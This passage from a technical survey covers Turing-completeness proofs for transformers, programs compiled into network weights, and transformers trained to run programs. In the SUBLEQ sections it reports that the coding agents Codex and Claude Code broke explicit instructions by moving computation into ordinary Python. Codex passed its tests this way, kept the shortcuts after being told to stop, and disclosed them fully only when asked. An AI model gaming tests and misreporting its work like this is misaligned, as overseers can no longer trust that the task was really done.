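The network finds the latest write by running a binary search over token numbers, settling one digit per layer. In the example, with six digits, tokens 2, 6 and 8 have the codes 000010, 000110 and 001000. The first layer tests whether any of them starts with 1, and the second whether any starts with 01. Both tests fail, so the first two digits are 0. The third layer tests for 001 and succeeds because of token 8, so the third digit is 1. The remaining layers test for 0011, 00101 and 001001. These tests all fail, so the last three digits are 0 and the result is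 001000. One more lookup fetches the c from token 8. Wei, Chen and Ma had used this kind of search in 2022, in a network that passed vectors rather than tokens from one step to the next.

In each test, attention goes to a token that fits, or to the opening token of the text if none does. In the third test, token 8 has a dot product of 9 with the query, the opening token has 8, and all the others have at most 7, so attention goes to token 8 and returns a 1. If no token fitted, the opening token would have the highest dot product and attention would return a 0. In every test, the highest dot product exceeds the next highest by at least 1 before the usual division by √d_k, whether the text has sixteen tokens or a billion.

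The rule table is simple to encode in a feed-forward layer, which holds one neuron for each combination of state and symbol. If there are four states and four symbols, each state and each symbol has a two-digit code, where each digit is −1 or 1. The neuron for "state q2, symbol a" multiplies each of the four digits it receives by the matching digit in the codes for q2 and a, adds up the products and subtracts 3. The result is 1 if all four digits agree. Otherwise it is negative, and the neuron outputs 0. When the neuron outputs 1, its outgoing weights write the codes for q0, c and "right" into the vector, and the last layer converts these into the next token.

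With hard attention, the network has 5r/2 + 8 layers, where r is the number of digits. The theorem requires enough digits to number every token in the text. The example needs six, which gives 23 layers. (With six digits, the run ends before the first head line.) The rule table takes up one feed-forward layer, and nearly all the rest of the network reads the log. This is also true for a universal machine: the one with 15 states and two symbols has 30 rules, so a few dozen neurons would be enough for its table.

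Brösamle and Eckstein also wrote a program that turns a Turing machine into a working network. To test it, they generated 10,000 random pairs of machines and inputs, but they skipped 70 to 80 percent of them because the machine didn't halt in time or left blanks in its output.

### From hard attention to 16-bit softmax

With margins that no longer shrink as the text grows, softmax can replace hardmax without enormous weights. If the best score leads all lower ones by β, the softmax weights over n tokens differ from the hardmax weights by a total of at most

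$$2n\,e^{-\beta}$$

so β only has to grow with the logarithm of n. Brösamle and Eckstein multiply all queries and keys by a constant c. For 65,536 tokens and attention heads of dimension 128, c ≈ 13.3 is enough.

Small errors remain and could add up from layer to layer. An additional feed-forward layer after each attention step removes them by moving any value within 1/4 of −1, 0 or 1 exactly onto that number. This doubles the number of layers. The correction works because only three values are permitted. In the older constructions, the number of possible values grows with the text, so a correcting layer would have to grow too. Errors also can't pass from one forward pass to the next, because the software feeds back only the chosen token.

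The resulting theorem is that, for any Turing machine and any time limit T, some softmax transformer simulates the machine on every input where the machine halts within T steps. The transformer writes a number of tokens proportional to the input length plus the number of steps the machine takes. Its depth and width grow with log T. Its internal values need only a fixed number of significant digits, though the range of the number format has to grow extremely slowly. The range of bfloat16 is enough for contexts of up to 2¹²⁶ tokens, about 8.5 · 10³⁷.

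The figure of 10³⁸ accounts only for rounding, and the number of layers in a real network sets a much lower limit. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate this limit for a network of GPT-3's size, which has 96 layers. Including a clean-up layer for each layer, this allows r = 16, which means a context of 65,536 tokens and a run of at least about 8,000 steps. By the same formula, a context of 2¹²⁶ tokens would take 646 layers. The number of layers needed grows slowly, since ten more layers quadruple the context. The network's width separately limits the size of the rule table. A machine with three tapes, ten symbols and 49 states just fits, with one neuron for each of its 49,000 combinations of state and tape symbols.

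The construction still differs from a deployed model in some ways. It adds binary position codes to the token vectors, where most current models use rotary encodings, and it leaves out layer normalization. The two researchers sketch how to adapt it to rotary encodings, which requires slightly more precision, and to layer normalization.

### Copying the tape instead of searching

A network can avoid searching for the latest write by repeatedly copying the tape, as Li and Wang's fixed-size transformers do. These simulate a Post machine, which has a finite set of states and a queue instead of a tape. Each token holds one tape symbol and the current state, and the window holds the whole tape, wrapped into a ring. Attention always reads the symbol under the head from the oldest token and the state from the newest, so it needs no score that combines matching with recency.

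For a tape of four cells holding a, a, b and a blank, a step to the right looks like this:

```
before    a  a  b  _
after     a  b  _  a
```

The network has written the first cell's new content at the back, the old token has dropped out of the window, and the second cell is now at the front. To step left, the network has to copy nearly the whole ring to bring the previous cell from the back to the front. A run of t steps on s cells can therefore take about t·s tokens. A million steps on 1,000 cells can take on the order of a billion tokens, compared with about two million for the log of changes. Their later construction uses several queues to replace the factor s with a small power of s, which is about 2 for 1,000 cells and an exponent of 0.1. This leaves out constant factors, which grow as the exponent shrinks.

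The position encoding has to change with the window's length because it has to point to the oldest token in the window. The result is therefore consistent with the limit Qiao and colleagues proved, which applies to a transformer whose position encoding is also fixed.

### Replacing the log with a summary

A log of changes grows with every step, even if the machine keeps rewriting the same few cells. Most of it soon becomes useless, since only the latest write to each cell matters. With summarized chain of thought, the model occasionally writes a summary, and the software then deletes everything else and lets the model continue from the summary alone. For a Turing machine, the summary consists of the tape, a mark at the head's position and the state. After step 4 of the example, with an asterisk for the head, it would be:

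```
a  c  b*  q0
```

Brösamle and Eckstein proved that the context then has to grow only with the number of cells the machine uses. If the model summarized after every step, it would copy the whole tape each time, and if it waited too long, the log would fill the context. Their network begins a new summary when the text is about four times as long as the input or summary it started from. It can detect when the text reaches this length by comparing digits, because multiplying a binary number by four shifts its digits by two places. For a machine that takes t steps on s cells with an input of length n, each stretch of text has at most 8(s + 3) tokens, and all the stretches together have at most 8t + 2n + 4.

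A machine that runs for a billion steps on 1,000 cells produces a complete log of about two billion tokens, and the network needs 176 layers to handle it. With summaries, no stretch is longer than 8,024 tokens and 86 layers are enough, although the summaries add to the total number of tokens written. Summaries also reduce computation, because attention compares each new token with everything in the context, which is now shorter. The software only deletes text and passes the summary back, so the network still applies every rule.

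Chenxiao Yang and colleagues had already proved a similar result in 2025 for hard attention and growing precision, with a method called PENCIL.

### The constructions side by side

In the table, t and s are the time and memory a particular run uses, and T and S are the limits the designer builds the network for. "Fixed" means the quantity doesn't depend on T or S. All entries omit constant factors and assume the machine reads its whole input.

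| Construction | Depth | Width | Precision | Tokens written | Context | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | fixed | fixed | log T | t | t | hard |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | fixed | fixed | log T | t | t | hard |
| Li and Wang, one queue | fixed | fixed | fixed | t·S | S | hard |
| Li and Wang, several queues | fixed | fixed | fixed | t·S^ε | S | hard |
| Jiang and colleagues | fixed | fixed | T | exponential in t | exponential in t | softmax |
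| Brösamle and Eckstein, full log | log T | log T | log log T | t | t | softmax |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, summaries | log S | log S | log log S | t | s | softmax |

*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025), in the fifth row, describes a network of fixed size that simulates Turing machines indirectly, through much slower machines that only count.

No construction is best in every column. Brösamle and Eckstein's is the closest to the networks that companies train, which have many layers, wide vectors and low precision. Whether depth has to grow with log T is an open question.

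### What the theorems leave out

All of these results show that suitable weights exist, but not whether training would find them. Qiu and colleagues make this point about their own universal network, which needn't resemble anything a transformer learns.

An existence theorem can also hold for a construction that no one could use. Li and Wang note that some fixed set of weights makes a transformer run Levin's universal search, which tries all possible programs in parallel. For any problem whose solutions are easy to check, this search is as fast as the best possible algorithm, up to a constant factor, but that factor is so large that the method is useless in practice.

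Even under more realistic assumptions, a proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them. Brösamle and Eckstein's theorems also cover finite-state automata, for which their network needs no written steps, but the two note that transformers are hard to train on such tasks. Their theory predicted the behaviour of small networks they trained on Sudoku better than the high-precision proofs did, but that is evidence about only one task. The proofs also don't establish that a trained network would have to work in the same way. A model could run Turing machines reliably without a binary search in any layer, so failing to find one wouldn't show that the model lacks this ability.

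## Compiling instruction sets and programs into weights

Writing real software as a Turing machine's rule table is impractical. To move from proofs to transformers that run ordinary programs, researchers have turned to instruction sets, the basic operations that processors carry out. Some researchers set the weights so that the network executes any program in its input, while others build one particular program into the weights.

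### One instruction in nine layers

The simplest instruction set has a single instruction, SUBLEQ, short for "subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero". It takes three addresses, a, b and c. The machine subtracts the number in cell a from the number in cell b and stores the result in cell b. If the result is zero or less, it jumps to instruction c. Otherwise it continues with the next instruction. This is enough to write any program. To add two numbers, for example, a program subtracts the first from a cell that holds zero, then subtracts the result from the second.

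Here is a loop that counts down. Cell 20 holds 1, cell 21 holds 3, cell 22 holds 0, and the instructions are at addresses 40 and 41:

```
40   20 21 42   subtract cell 20 from cell 21; if the result is zero or less, go to 42
41   22 22 40   subtract cell 22 from itself; this always gives zero, so go to 40
```

Cell 21 goes from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0, and then the program leaves the loop.

Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023), in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, chose weights that make a transformer execute one SUBLEQ instruction per pass. The input is a row of vectors, one for each memory cell and each instruction, plus a few that serve as a scratchpad. Each vector includes its own address, in the binary code of −1s and 1s that Brösamle and Eckstein also use. The scratchpad holds the program counter, the address of the instruction to execute. The transformer is "looped" because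 all the output vectors of each pass become the input to the next.

Suppose that the counter is at 40 and cell 21 has come down to 1. In a row of 64 vectors, addresses have six digits, and the nine layers do the following:

1. Fetch the instruction. The first layer uses the counter, 101000, as a query. Its dot product is 6 with the address of vector 40 and at most 4 with any other, so attention copies the numbers 20, 21 and 42 into the scratchpad.
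2. Fetch the operands. The second layer uses 20 and 21 as queries in the same way and brings back the contents of those cells, 1 and 1.
3. Subtract. Feed-forward layers compute 1 − 1 = 0.
4. Write. Another attention layer copies the 0 into cell 21, where it replaces the 1.
5. Branch. The last layers test whether the result is zero or less. It is, so they set the counter to 42. If it had been positive, they would have added 1 to the counter.

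Because the loop feeds the whole row back into the network, the network can overwrite a cell and doesn't have to search a log for the latest write, as a language model writing text would. Nine layers are enough for a program of any length, although longer rows need longer addresses. Giannou and colleagues also replaced the subtraction with other operations, such as matrix multiplication. The resulting networks, with at most 13 layers, could run a calculator and an algorithm that trains another small neural network.

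Turkcan's *Loom* applies the same idea to C programs. A compiler translates each program into instructions from a set of 22, which a looped eight-layer transformer executes. The smallest version stores the machine's whole state in a 146 × 512 array and has room for 320 instructions. The largest uses a 164 × 2,048 array and has room for 1,792.

In *Can You Train a Computer?*, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the SUBLEQ paper's authors, describes giving the SUBLEQ problem to two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. The agents could train the network or set its weights by hand, but they weren't allowed to program the SUBLEQ logic into the forward pass. Both tried training first and failed. Codex then added ordinary Python code to the forward pass to round the results and decide the jumps. Its system passed the tests, although much of the computation took place outside the transformer.

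Claude Code also took a shortcut at first, doing the subtraction in Python and using a non-standard form of attention. After Papailiopoulos objected, it built a standard transformer with hand-set weights that passed all the tests. This network has four layers instead of nine, and the agent argued that three would not be enough. However, it needs a vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens, one for each integer the machine can handle, which is roughly the 16-bit range. The same scheme for 32-bit integers would need more than four billion tokens. Later, with more guidance, Claude Code did train a SUBLEQ transformer.

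### Languages that compile to transformers

The SUBLEQ transformer is an interpreter, so its program can change while its weights stay the same. To build a particular program into the weights, it helps to have a programming language whose operations match a transformer's parts. Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced such a language, RASP, in 2021. This RASP program reverses a text:

```
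opposite = length - 1 - indices
flip     = select(indices, opposite, ==)
reverse  = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

Each variable holds one value per position in the text. On the input "stop", `indices` is 0, 1, 2, 3 and `length` is 4 everywhere, so `opposite` is 3, 2, 1, 0. The `select` operation compares every position's index with every position's `opposite` value and marks the pairs that match, just as attention matches keys with queries. The `aggregate` operation fetches the values at the selected positions and averages them if there are several. Position 0 selects position 3 and receives its "p", and the full output is "pots". The arithmetic in the first line needs nothing from other positions, so a feed-forward layer can do it.

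Tracr, a compiler David Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, turns RASP programs into transformer weights. It gives each variable its own part of the vector and turns each pair of `select` and `aggregate` operations into an attention head and the arithmetic into feed-forward layers. The reversal program needs at least two layers because the network has to use attention once to find the length before it can look up the opposite position.

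Tracr's designers know exactly how its networks work, so researchers can use them to check whether a method for analysing networks finds the right mechanism. Researchers can also try to recover RASP programs from trained networks. But a network compiled to reverse text can do nothing else, so it is not a general computer. RASP also has no loops, so the number of layers fixes the number of steps. Peter Shaw and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with ALTA, a language and compiler for transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly. Their programs include parity and addition for inputs of any length. But *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of language models and compilers, concludes that this kind of compilation is still severely limited in the program size and variety of operations it can handle.

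Bates (2026), in *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks*, starts from a Turing machine instead. The user supplies the rule table, and the library produces a transformer that simulates the machine. It implements the network that Wei, Chen and Ma designed, including their binary search for the latest write. Most of the remaining parts are logic gates. If x and y are each 0 or 1, a single neuron computes AND:

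$$x \wedge y = \text{ReLU}(x+y-1)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0, so the result is 1 only if both inputs are 1. The library combines such gates into adders that update the position of the head. It adds 1 to move right and adds a number whose binary digits are all 1 to move left. With seven digits, 0000101 plus 1111111 gives 0000100 after the extra leading digit is dropped, so the head moves from cell 5 to cell 4.

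Bates's example is a Turing machine with six states and five symbols that checks whether every parenthesis in a string has a partner. For runs of up to 100 steps, the network needs vectors of 59 numbers and nine layers of attention to earlier steps, seven of them for the binary search. One more attention layer reads the original tape. As in most of the proofs, each Turing machine has its own network.

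*Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) uses a more realistic machine, the word-RAM, which is a model of an ordinary computer whose numbered memory cells each hold a fixed number of bits. The paper presents a compiler from word-RAM programs to transformers and another from transformers back to word-RAM programs. With cells of w bits, the transformer needs on the order of w tokens for each step of the program.

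Language models can now do some of this work without a compiler. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), frontier models read the description and source code of a game and wrote the weights of a small network to play it. They appear to have designed a rule-based strategy and translated it into on/off switches. Only 815 of one network's 20,486 weights were nonzero. But every model scored higher when it wrote its strategy as ordinary code.

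### Percepta's WebAssembly interpreter

In March 2026 the company Percepta announced a transformer that executes WebAssembly, a low-level instruction set that compilers can translate C and C++ into (Tzamos, 2026, *Can LLMs Be Computers?*). A user can write a program in C, compile it, and put the result in the network's prompt. The network then writes an execution trace, using at most five tokens per instruction.

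WebAssembly keeps its intermediate results on a stack, a list that grows and shrinks at one end. To compute 3 + 5, the network writes:

| Instruction | Bytes written | Change in stack height | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| push 3 | 03 00 00 00 | +1 | 3 |
| push 5 | 05 00 00 00 | +1 | 3, 5 |
| add | 08 00 00 00 | −1 | 8 |

Each number takes four tokens, one per byte, and a fifth token records the change in stack height. Before executing the addition, the network sums the earlier changes to get the current height, which is two. It then has to look up the values most recently written to slots 2 and 1 in the trace.

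Each of these lookups uses an attention head whose queries and keys have only two numbers. An entry stored at address j has the key (2j, −j²), and a search for address i uses the query (i, 1). Their dot product is

$$(i,1)\cdot(2j,-j^2)=2ij-j^2=i^2-(i-j)^2$$

which is highest when j = i. In a search for address 5, the scores are:

| Address | Key | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | (6, −9) | 30 − 9 = 21 |
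| 4 | (8, −16) | 40 − 16 = 24 |
| 5 | (10, −25) | 50 − 25 = 25 |
| 6 | (12, −36) | 60 − 36 = 24 |
| 7 | (14, −49) | 70 − 49 = 21 |

The post prints the key without the minus sign, which must be a mistake, because every search would then return the highest address. It also doesn't explain how the head picks the latest of several writes to one address. Those writes have the same key, and the post's version of hard attention averages ties. Adding a small recency bonus to the key's second number would solve this, as in the Turing machine constructions.

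Those constructions use the same formula for their tape, and it has the same weakness in low precision. The scores grow with the square of the address, and a 32-bit floating-point number can represent every integer only up to 2²⁴, or 4,096². Beyond address 4,096, rounding can therefore erase the correct address's lead of 1 over the next-highest score. With 64-bit numbers, this starts at around address 95 million.

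Percepta adds a faster way to find the best key. Ordinary attention computes a score for every earlier token, so each new token takes longer than the one before. If each key has only two numbers, the keys are points in a plane, and the best match for a query is the point furthest in the query's direction. This point must be on the convex hull, the outline formed by a rubber band stretched around all the points. Along the relevant part of the outline, the scores rise to a single peak and then fall, so a search can compare two neighbouring points, discard the side where the scores fall, and repeat. For a million points, this takes about 20 rounds, whereas ordinary attention would compute a million scores. The shortcut depends on hard attention, since softmax would need every score.

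Tzamos reports that the network generated more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor and solved a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes. It ran a standard Sudoku solver compiled to WebAssembly, so if the interpreter is correct, the network's answers are as reliable as the solver's.

### Rebuilding it, and where the weights came from

The post came without code or weights, but a software architect and an AI agent rebuilt the design from the description in a day and a half. The agent wrote up the result in austegard.com's *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*. Their transformer has 12 instructions and 964 compiled parameters. It ran programs with loops and jumps, such as Fibonacci numbers and multiplication by repeated addition, and its traces matched a conventional interpreter's token for token on every test program. With 50,000 stored entries, the fast lookup was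 35 times as fast as scanning them all. The agent rightly found the talk of convex hulls slightly misleading, since every point on a parabola is on the hull and computing the hull eliminates none of them. The lookup is fast because the attention scores along the parabola have a single peak, which can be found without checking every entry.

This confirms that the lookup and the basic design work, but it doesn't confirm Percepta's speed or its full WebAssembly interpreter, which needs many more instructions. oaustegard's *llm-as-computer* documents a later version with 55 instructions modelled on WebAssembly's. It runs 2.1 to 3.1 million steps per second in Python and 67 to 126 million in Mojo, a faster language. At the top speed, a 3 GHz processor would have about 24 clock cycles per step, which is hardly any time for a transformer's matrix multiplications. The Mojo figures therefore probably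 describe a conventional program that follows the same design.

The weights of Percepta's network were almost certainly compiled rather than trained, though the company's post is confusingly worded and its readers have disagreed about this. Tzamos writes that the model "learns an interpreter", and also that networks with two-number attention heads can be trained efficiently. But the sentence after the first remark mentions "the compilation machinery we built for generating those weights". The post describes no training data, objective or run, and its guarantee of correct execution would make little sense for a trained network. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) also lists the weights as the product of mathematical optimization over a constructed design, not of training on examples.

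Despite the post's title, the network is a dedicated interpreter, not a language model. The code in the post specifies seven layers and vectors of 36 numbers, or about 64,000 weights excluding the token embeddings. The post only proposes combining the network with a model that can read and write ordinary text.

### Joining compiled programs to a language model

A language model can already write a program and have ordinary software run it, which is far faster than running it inside the network. Percepta's network generates 30,000 tokens per second and uses one to five tokens per instruction, so it executes between 6,000 and 30,000 instructions per second, while an ordinary processor executes billions. Defenders of the approach reply that a program inside the network could be connected to what the network has learned. The model might use the program's intermediate results, and training might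 adjust the model through the program itself, which is impossible if the program runs in a separate tool.

Sah compiled circuits for adding, subtracting and multiplying numbers of up to six digits into two pretrained language models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B. Each circuit occupies extra dimensions alongside the model's own. It takes over when the text contains a calculation it can handle, and the model then finishes the sentence. The share of answers that began with the right number rose from 16 to 97 percent for Granite and from 47 to 99.5 percent for Qwen. Sending the calculations to an external Python program gave 100 percent.

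These are fixed circuits without loops, not a processor, despite the paper's title. They also did little for reasoning, raising scores on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, only from 73.2 to 74.2 percent and from 75.6 to 76.4 percent. The circuits respond to a sum written in a particular format but don't respond to longer chains of operations, so the model can't use them whenever it needs arithmetic.

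*LM2* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) describes Divyansh Agrawal's Qwenputer, which gives the language model Qwen3.5-4B extra layers that act as a processor for RISC-V, an instruction set used in real chips. An extended version, QwenPU, can run a C program that implements a language model with 260,000 parameters. The large model uses about 25,000 tokens to produce one character of the small model's story.

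Chawla and Dhiman avoid most of this overhead by giving up generality. They trained a small story generator using only whole-number arithmetic and on/off neurons, then compiled it into 40 layers added to Qwen3.5-0.8B. This system needs one token per character, but it can only generate stories, and it predicts text less well than the model QwenPU runs. The added layers output zero while Qwen processes ordinary text, and Qwen's own layers contribute nothing while the generator writes. Outside software prompts Qwen to determine whether the user wants a story, then selects which set of layers responds.

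Some projects use training to join compiled programs to learned weights. Sah cites work by Weng and colleagues, who attached compiled rule modules to a language model through trained connections, and by Vergara-Browne and Soto, who trained a language model to incorporate a program compiled by Tracr. These programs are small and task-specific, and none of these systems trains a language model through the execution of a general interpreter.

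Percepta's fast lookup would make training especially difficult. Training works by measuring how tiny changes in the network's weights affect the output. But the lookup uses hard attention, which picks a single entry, and a tiny change in the query almost never changes which entry is picked. Training would therefore get no signal about how to improve the query. Tzamos suggests applying softmax to the few best entries instead, which would provide some signal, but the post reports no experiment with this.

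## Training a transformer to run programs it has never seen

Researchers began training networks to execute programs before transformers existed. *Learning to Execute* (Zaremba and Sutskever, 2014) trained a recurrent network to read short Python programs character by character and write out the number each one prints. The network read each program only once and had a fixed amount of memory, so the paper left out programs that needed more, such as those with nested loops. The reported accuracy also overstates the network's ability, because the network was given the correct earlier digits of each answer when predicting the next one. *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) gave a network an external memory. Each read or write is spread across all memory locations, with weights that add up to 1, which makes the system differentiable and so trainable by gradient descent.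 After training on copying sequences of up to 20 items, it copied sequences of 50 with very few mistakes. At 120 items it wrote one item twice, which shifted all the later ones by one place.

A Neural Turing Machine learns a single algorithm each time someone trains it, so it resembles one particular Turing machine rather than a universal one. In *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, Reed and de Freitas (2015) tried to train an interpreter. Their system has one recurrent core, shared by all programs, and a memory that stores a vector for each program. Given a program's vector and a view of the data, the core selects the next subprogram to call and its arguments, or returns to the caller. Reed and de Freitas trained it on execution traces, which for an addition record every carry, written digit and pointer move. One core learned to add, to sort and to turn pictures of cars to a standard angle,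 using 21 subprograms. After training on lists of up to 20 numbers, it could sort lists of up to about 60, but it miscounted its sweeps on longer ones. It also learned to find the largest number in a list after Reed and de Freitas froze the core and trained only two new program vectors.

A user still couldn't write a new program for this system, because each program's vector had to come from training on traces of that program. Jonathon Cai, Richard Shin and Dawn Song added recursion in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* (2017), which let a program call itself, but they also trained on full execution traces. Xiao, Liao and Yuan (2018), in *Improving the Universality and Learnability of Neural Programmer-Interpreters with Combinator Abstraction*, pointed out that it was unclear which programs a fixed core could interpret. They limited the core to four general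 patterns (sequence, choice and two forms of recursion) and built other programs from those. All of these systems had parts built specifically to run programs. As far as Papailiopoulos could find, nobody had trained an ordinary transformer to be a general-purpose computer before he tried it again in 2026.

### A computer trained on single steps

SUBLEQ, the one-instruction language that Giannou and colleagues had built into a transformer by hand, is a natural first target because there is only one rule to learn. A network that correctly executes one instruction from any memory state can run any program that fits in that memory, if each output becomes the next input. The training data therefore doesn't need to include complete runs. A short conventional program can generate examples with very little computation by filling a memory at random, executing one instruction, and recording the states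 before and after.

About two years earlier, one of Papailiopoulos's students had trained a small transformer on such pairs. They gave up after a couple of weeks without success, blaming the enormous number of possible programs and memory states. *Training-Looped-Transformers* by JackCai1206 (2023), a public code repository, documents a similar attempt with 100,000 random pairs, a machine with 8 memory cells and 8 instructions, and a 16-layer network that had to produce every number bit by bit. The repository gives no result. In 2026 the coding agents Claude Code and Codex both failed at first too.

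With guidance from Papailiopoulos, Claude Code eventually trained a standard transformer with 4.9 million parameters, six layers and vectors of 256 numbers. The transformer simulates a machine with 32 memory cells, each holding a whole number from −128 to 127. Its input is 33 tokens, one for the program counter and one for each cell, so the program must share the cells with its data. Each instruction consists of three addresses, so a program of eight instructions fills 24 cells and leaves eight for data. Papailiopoulos compares the machine to the Manchester Baby of 1948, the first electronic stored-program computer, which had 32 words of 32 bits.

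Papailiopoulos thinks the most important change may have been to the tokens. Claude Code had started with a separate token for each of about 65,000 integers, and he suggested splitting numbers into bytes, which requires only 256 tokens. Every number in the final machine is a single byte, so there are only 65,536 pairs of numbers to subtract, compared with more than four billion pairs of two-byte numbers. Training could cover most of the smaller set, and the network may have learned subtraction as a table. It can't have memorized the states of the whole machine, though, because 33 bytes can take more than 10⁷⁹ combinations of values, so it has to pick out the right cells whatever the others contain.

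A second obstacle was that a network could score well by copying its input. One SUBLEQ step changes only two of the 33 tokens, the program counter and the cell that receives the result, so copying gets 94 percent of the tokens right without any learning of SUBLEQ. If training weights all tokens equally, the two changed tokens get only 6 percent of the weight. The successful run multiplied the errors on those two tokens by 100, which raised their share to 87 percent. It also used a curriculum that moved from easier examples to harder ones, and Papailiopoulos says that some of Claude Code's own ideas for the curriculum made a difference.

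He doesn't report what happens if one of these changes is left out, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. He reports that a wide six-layer network did far better than a narrow twelve-layer one, and concludes that width is the bottleneck. But the wide network also had about twice as many parameters (4.9 million against 2.4 million), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width.

The trained network correctly executed all of the roughly 3,700 held-out single steps. When run in a loop on programs for Fibonacci numbers, multiplication, division and square roots, it executed more than 99.5 percent of about 800 runs correctly. The longest correct run computed the square root of 100 in 61 steps. Multiplication was not entirely unseen, because the training data included individual steps from multiplication runs, though never a whole run.

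Almost all the errors were copying errors. The network was always right on the tokens that a step should change, but it occasionally lost one of the roughly 30 values that should have stayed the same. A run of 61 steps involves 1,891 such copies. If one copy in a thousand failed, about 85 percent of runs that long would contain a mistake, so the actual rate must be well below that. The 100-to-1 weighting may have made copying worse, because each copying mistake counted a hundredth as much as a mistake in the computation.

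Both agents kept moving parts of SUBLEQ into ordinary code, against Papailiopoulos's instructions. Codex's code decided the jumps, and it also fetched the current instruction and the two numbers that instruction needed before the transformer received anything, which left very little for the transformer to learn. Claude Code modified the attention mechanism at one point and moved the program counter outside the network at another, and Papailiopoulos caught both changes. Codex spent about 36 hours on 27 versions of a harder machine, with numbers up to about 8 million. Its network learned where to write and when to jump but got large values wrong, and it never reached the required 99 percent. Codex also kept using shortcuts after Papailiopoulos told it to stop.

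Papailiopoulos warns against reading this as a contest between the two agents, since he gave Claude Code technical advice and Codex mostly encouragement. Codex's first system passed the whole test suite despite using shortcuts, which Codex listed in full only when he asked. That is a good reason not to accept a set of passed test programs as proof that a network is a computer.

### The MicroPy language

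Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, trained a transformer on a language much closer to the ones programmers use. MicroPy has named procedures, conditions, recursion and data that a program can change. The data consist of objects with attributes. A string of bits, for example, is a chain of objects in which each has a "value" and, unless it is the last, a "next". Slightly simplified, this procedure does the job of INVERT, writing the flipped bits into a second chain:

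```
flip(b, c):
    set c.value to the opposite of b.value
    if b has a next bit:
        flip(b.next, c.next)
```

MicroPy has only seven primitive operations: choosing between two expressions, testing whether two objects are equal, checking whether an object has an attribute, reading an attribute, setting an attribute, doing two things in order, and trying something with the option of undoing it. It has no built-in arithmetic, so even addition is a procedure that works through two strings of bits.

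Conventional software first breaks each program into numbered expressions with one operation apiece. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with two procedures, foo and bar, that simply return their argument. To evaluate foo(bar(obj1)), the network receives these definitions:

```
foo(x) = Exp3        Exp1 = bar(obj1)
bar(x) = Exp4        Exp2 = foo(Exp1)
                     Exp3 = value of x
                     Exp4 = value of x
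```

The rest of the input lists any pending changes to attributes, the current values of variables, and a stack of unfinished work. At the start, the stack contains only Exp2. Each step is either a retrieval or a rewrite. A retrieval replaces a name with its entry in the input, such as the definition of an expression or the latest value of a variable. A rewrite carries out an operation, for example by replacing "if true, then Exp7, else Exp8" with Exp7.

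The first step here is a retrieval. The stack ends with a marker that opens a piece of work, followed by Exp2. If the word "call" stands for that marker, and "return" for the one that closes the work, the network's output is:

```
input ends with      call Exp2
network writes       → call foo(Exp1) return
```

To produce this, the network has to use attention to find the definition of Exp2 among the others and copy it. It writes nothing else in this step. Software then deletes the finished part and passes the shortened text back to the network.

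### Erasing finished work

The deletion follows a rule from Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025), in *PENCIL*, which Xu and colleagues write as

$$\alpha\ \text{call}\ \beta\ \rightarrow\ \gamma\ \text{return}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\alpha\ \gamma$$

Here β is the work in progress, γ is its result, and α is everything before it. The software removes β and the markers around it and keeps γ. In the example, β is Exp2 and γ is "call foo(Exp1)", so the stack now ends with a call to foo. A condensed version of the run looks like this, with a bar between the levels of the stack:

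```
stack                                  what the step did
Exp2
foo(Exp1)                              looked up Exp2
foo(Exp1) | Exp1                       started on foo's argument
foo(Exp1) | bar(obj1)                  looked up Exp1
foo(Exp1) | x = obj1 | Exp4            looked up bar and set x
foo(Exp1) | x = obj1 | value of x      looked up Exp4
foo(Exp1) | x = obj1 | obj1            looked up x
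foo(Exp1) | obj1                       returned from bar
```

The same sequence then repeats for foo, and the result is obj1. By the last line shown, all that remains of the call to bar is its answer. The stack grows with the depth of nested calls, not the number of steps taken.

Since γ can itself start with a call, a procedure can end by calling another and leave nothing of its own on the stack. The `flip` procedure ends by calling itself, so each call can replace the previous one. This technique, known as tail recursion, lets a loop run for any number of rounds without the stack getting deeper.

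Yang and colleagues had developed the rule for puzzles that require a lot of search. In one kind, quantified Boolean formulas, the task is to decide whether a logical formula holds when some variables may take any value and others need only one suitable value. With ten variables, the rule cut the longest text the network had to handle from 151,661 tokens to 649. A network that erased its finished work answered every test question of that size correctly, while one that kept everything answered 73 percent correctly. On Einstein's puzzle, where the task is to work out from clues who lives in each of five houses, a network with 25 million parameters reached 97 percent accuracy. The training traces in these experiments came from algorithms for the particular puzzles. MicroPy applies the rule to an interpreter, so the algorithm can come from the prompt.

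### Random programs as training data

Xu and colleagues reasoned, as with SUBLEQ, that an interpreter has a small, fixed set of moves, and that a network that has learned all of them can execute any program that fits in its context window. They therefore didn't try to collect a representative set of useful programs.

Two samplers generate the training examples. The first builds random programs from a grammar, within limits on size and depth, and runs them on a conventional interpreter. The programs are valid but meaningless, and each step of each run can serve as an example. Some situations rarely come up this way, such as a lookup at the bottom of a deep stack with many pending changes around it.

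The other sampler first draws a plan for a single step. The plan specifies the pieces of unfinished work on the stack, the lookup at the end, and the variable values and attribute changes the step requires. The sampler then constructs a program that reaches this step, runs it, and keeps only that step. Sometimes it inserts the program into a larger random one, so that irrelevant variables and changes surround the information the network needs.

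No program in the training data ran for more than 128 steps. The network is a standard transformer with 59.5 million parameters, ten layers and a context window of 4,096 tokens. Training used about 490 billion tokens over 250,000 updates and took roughly a week on eight GPUs.

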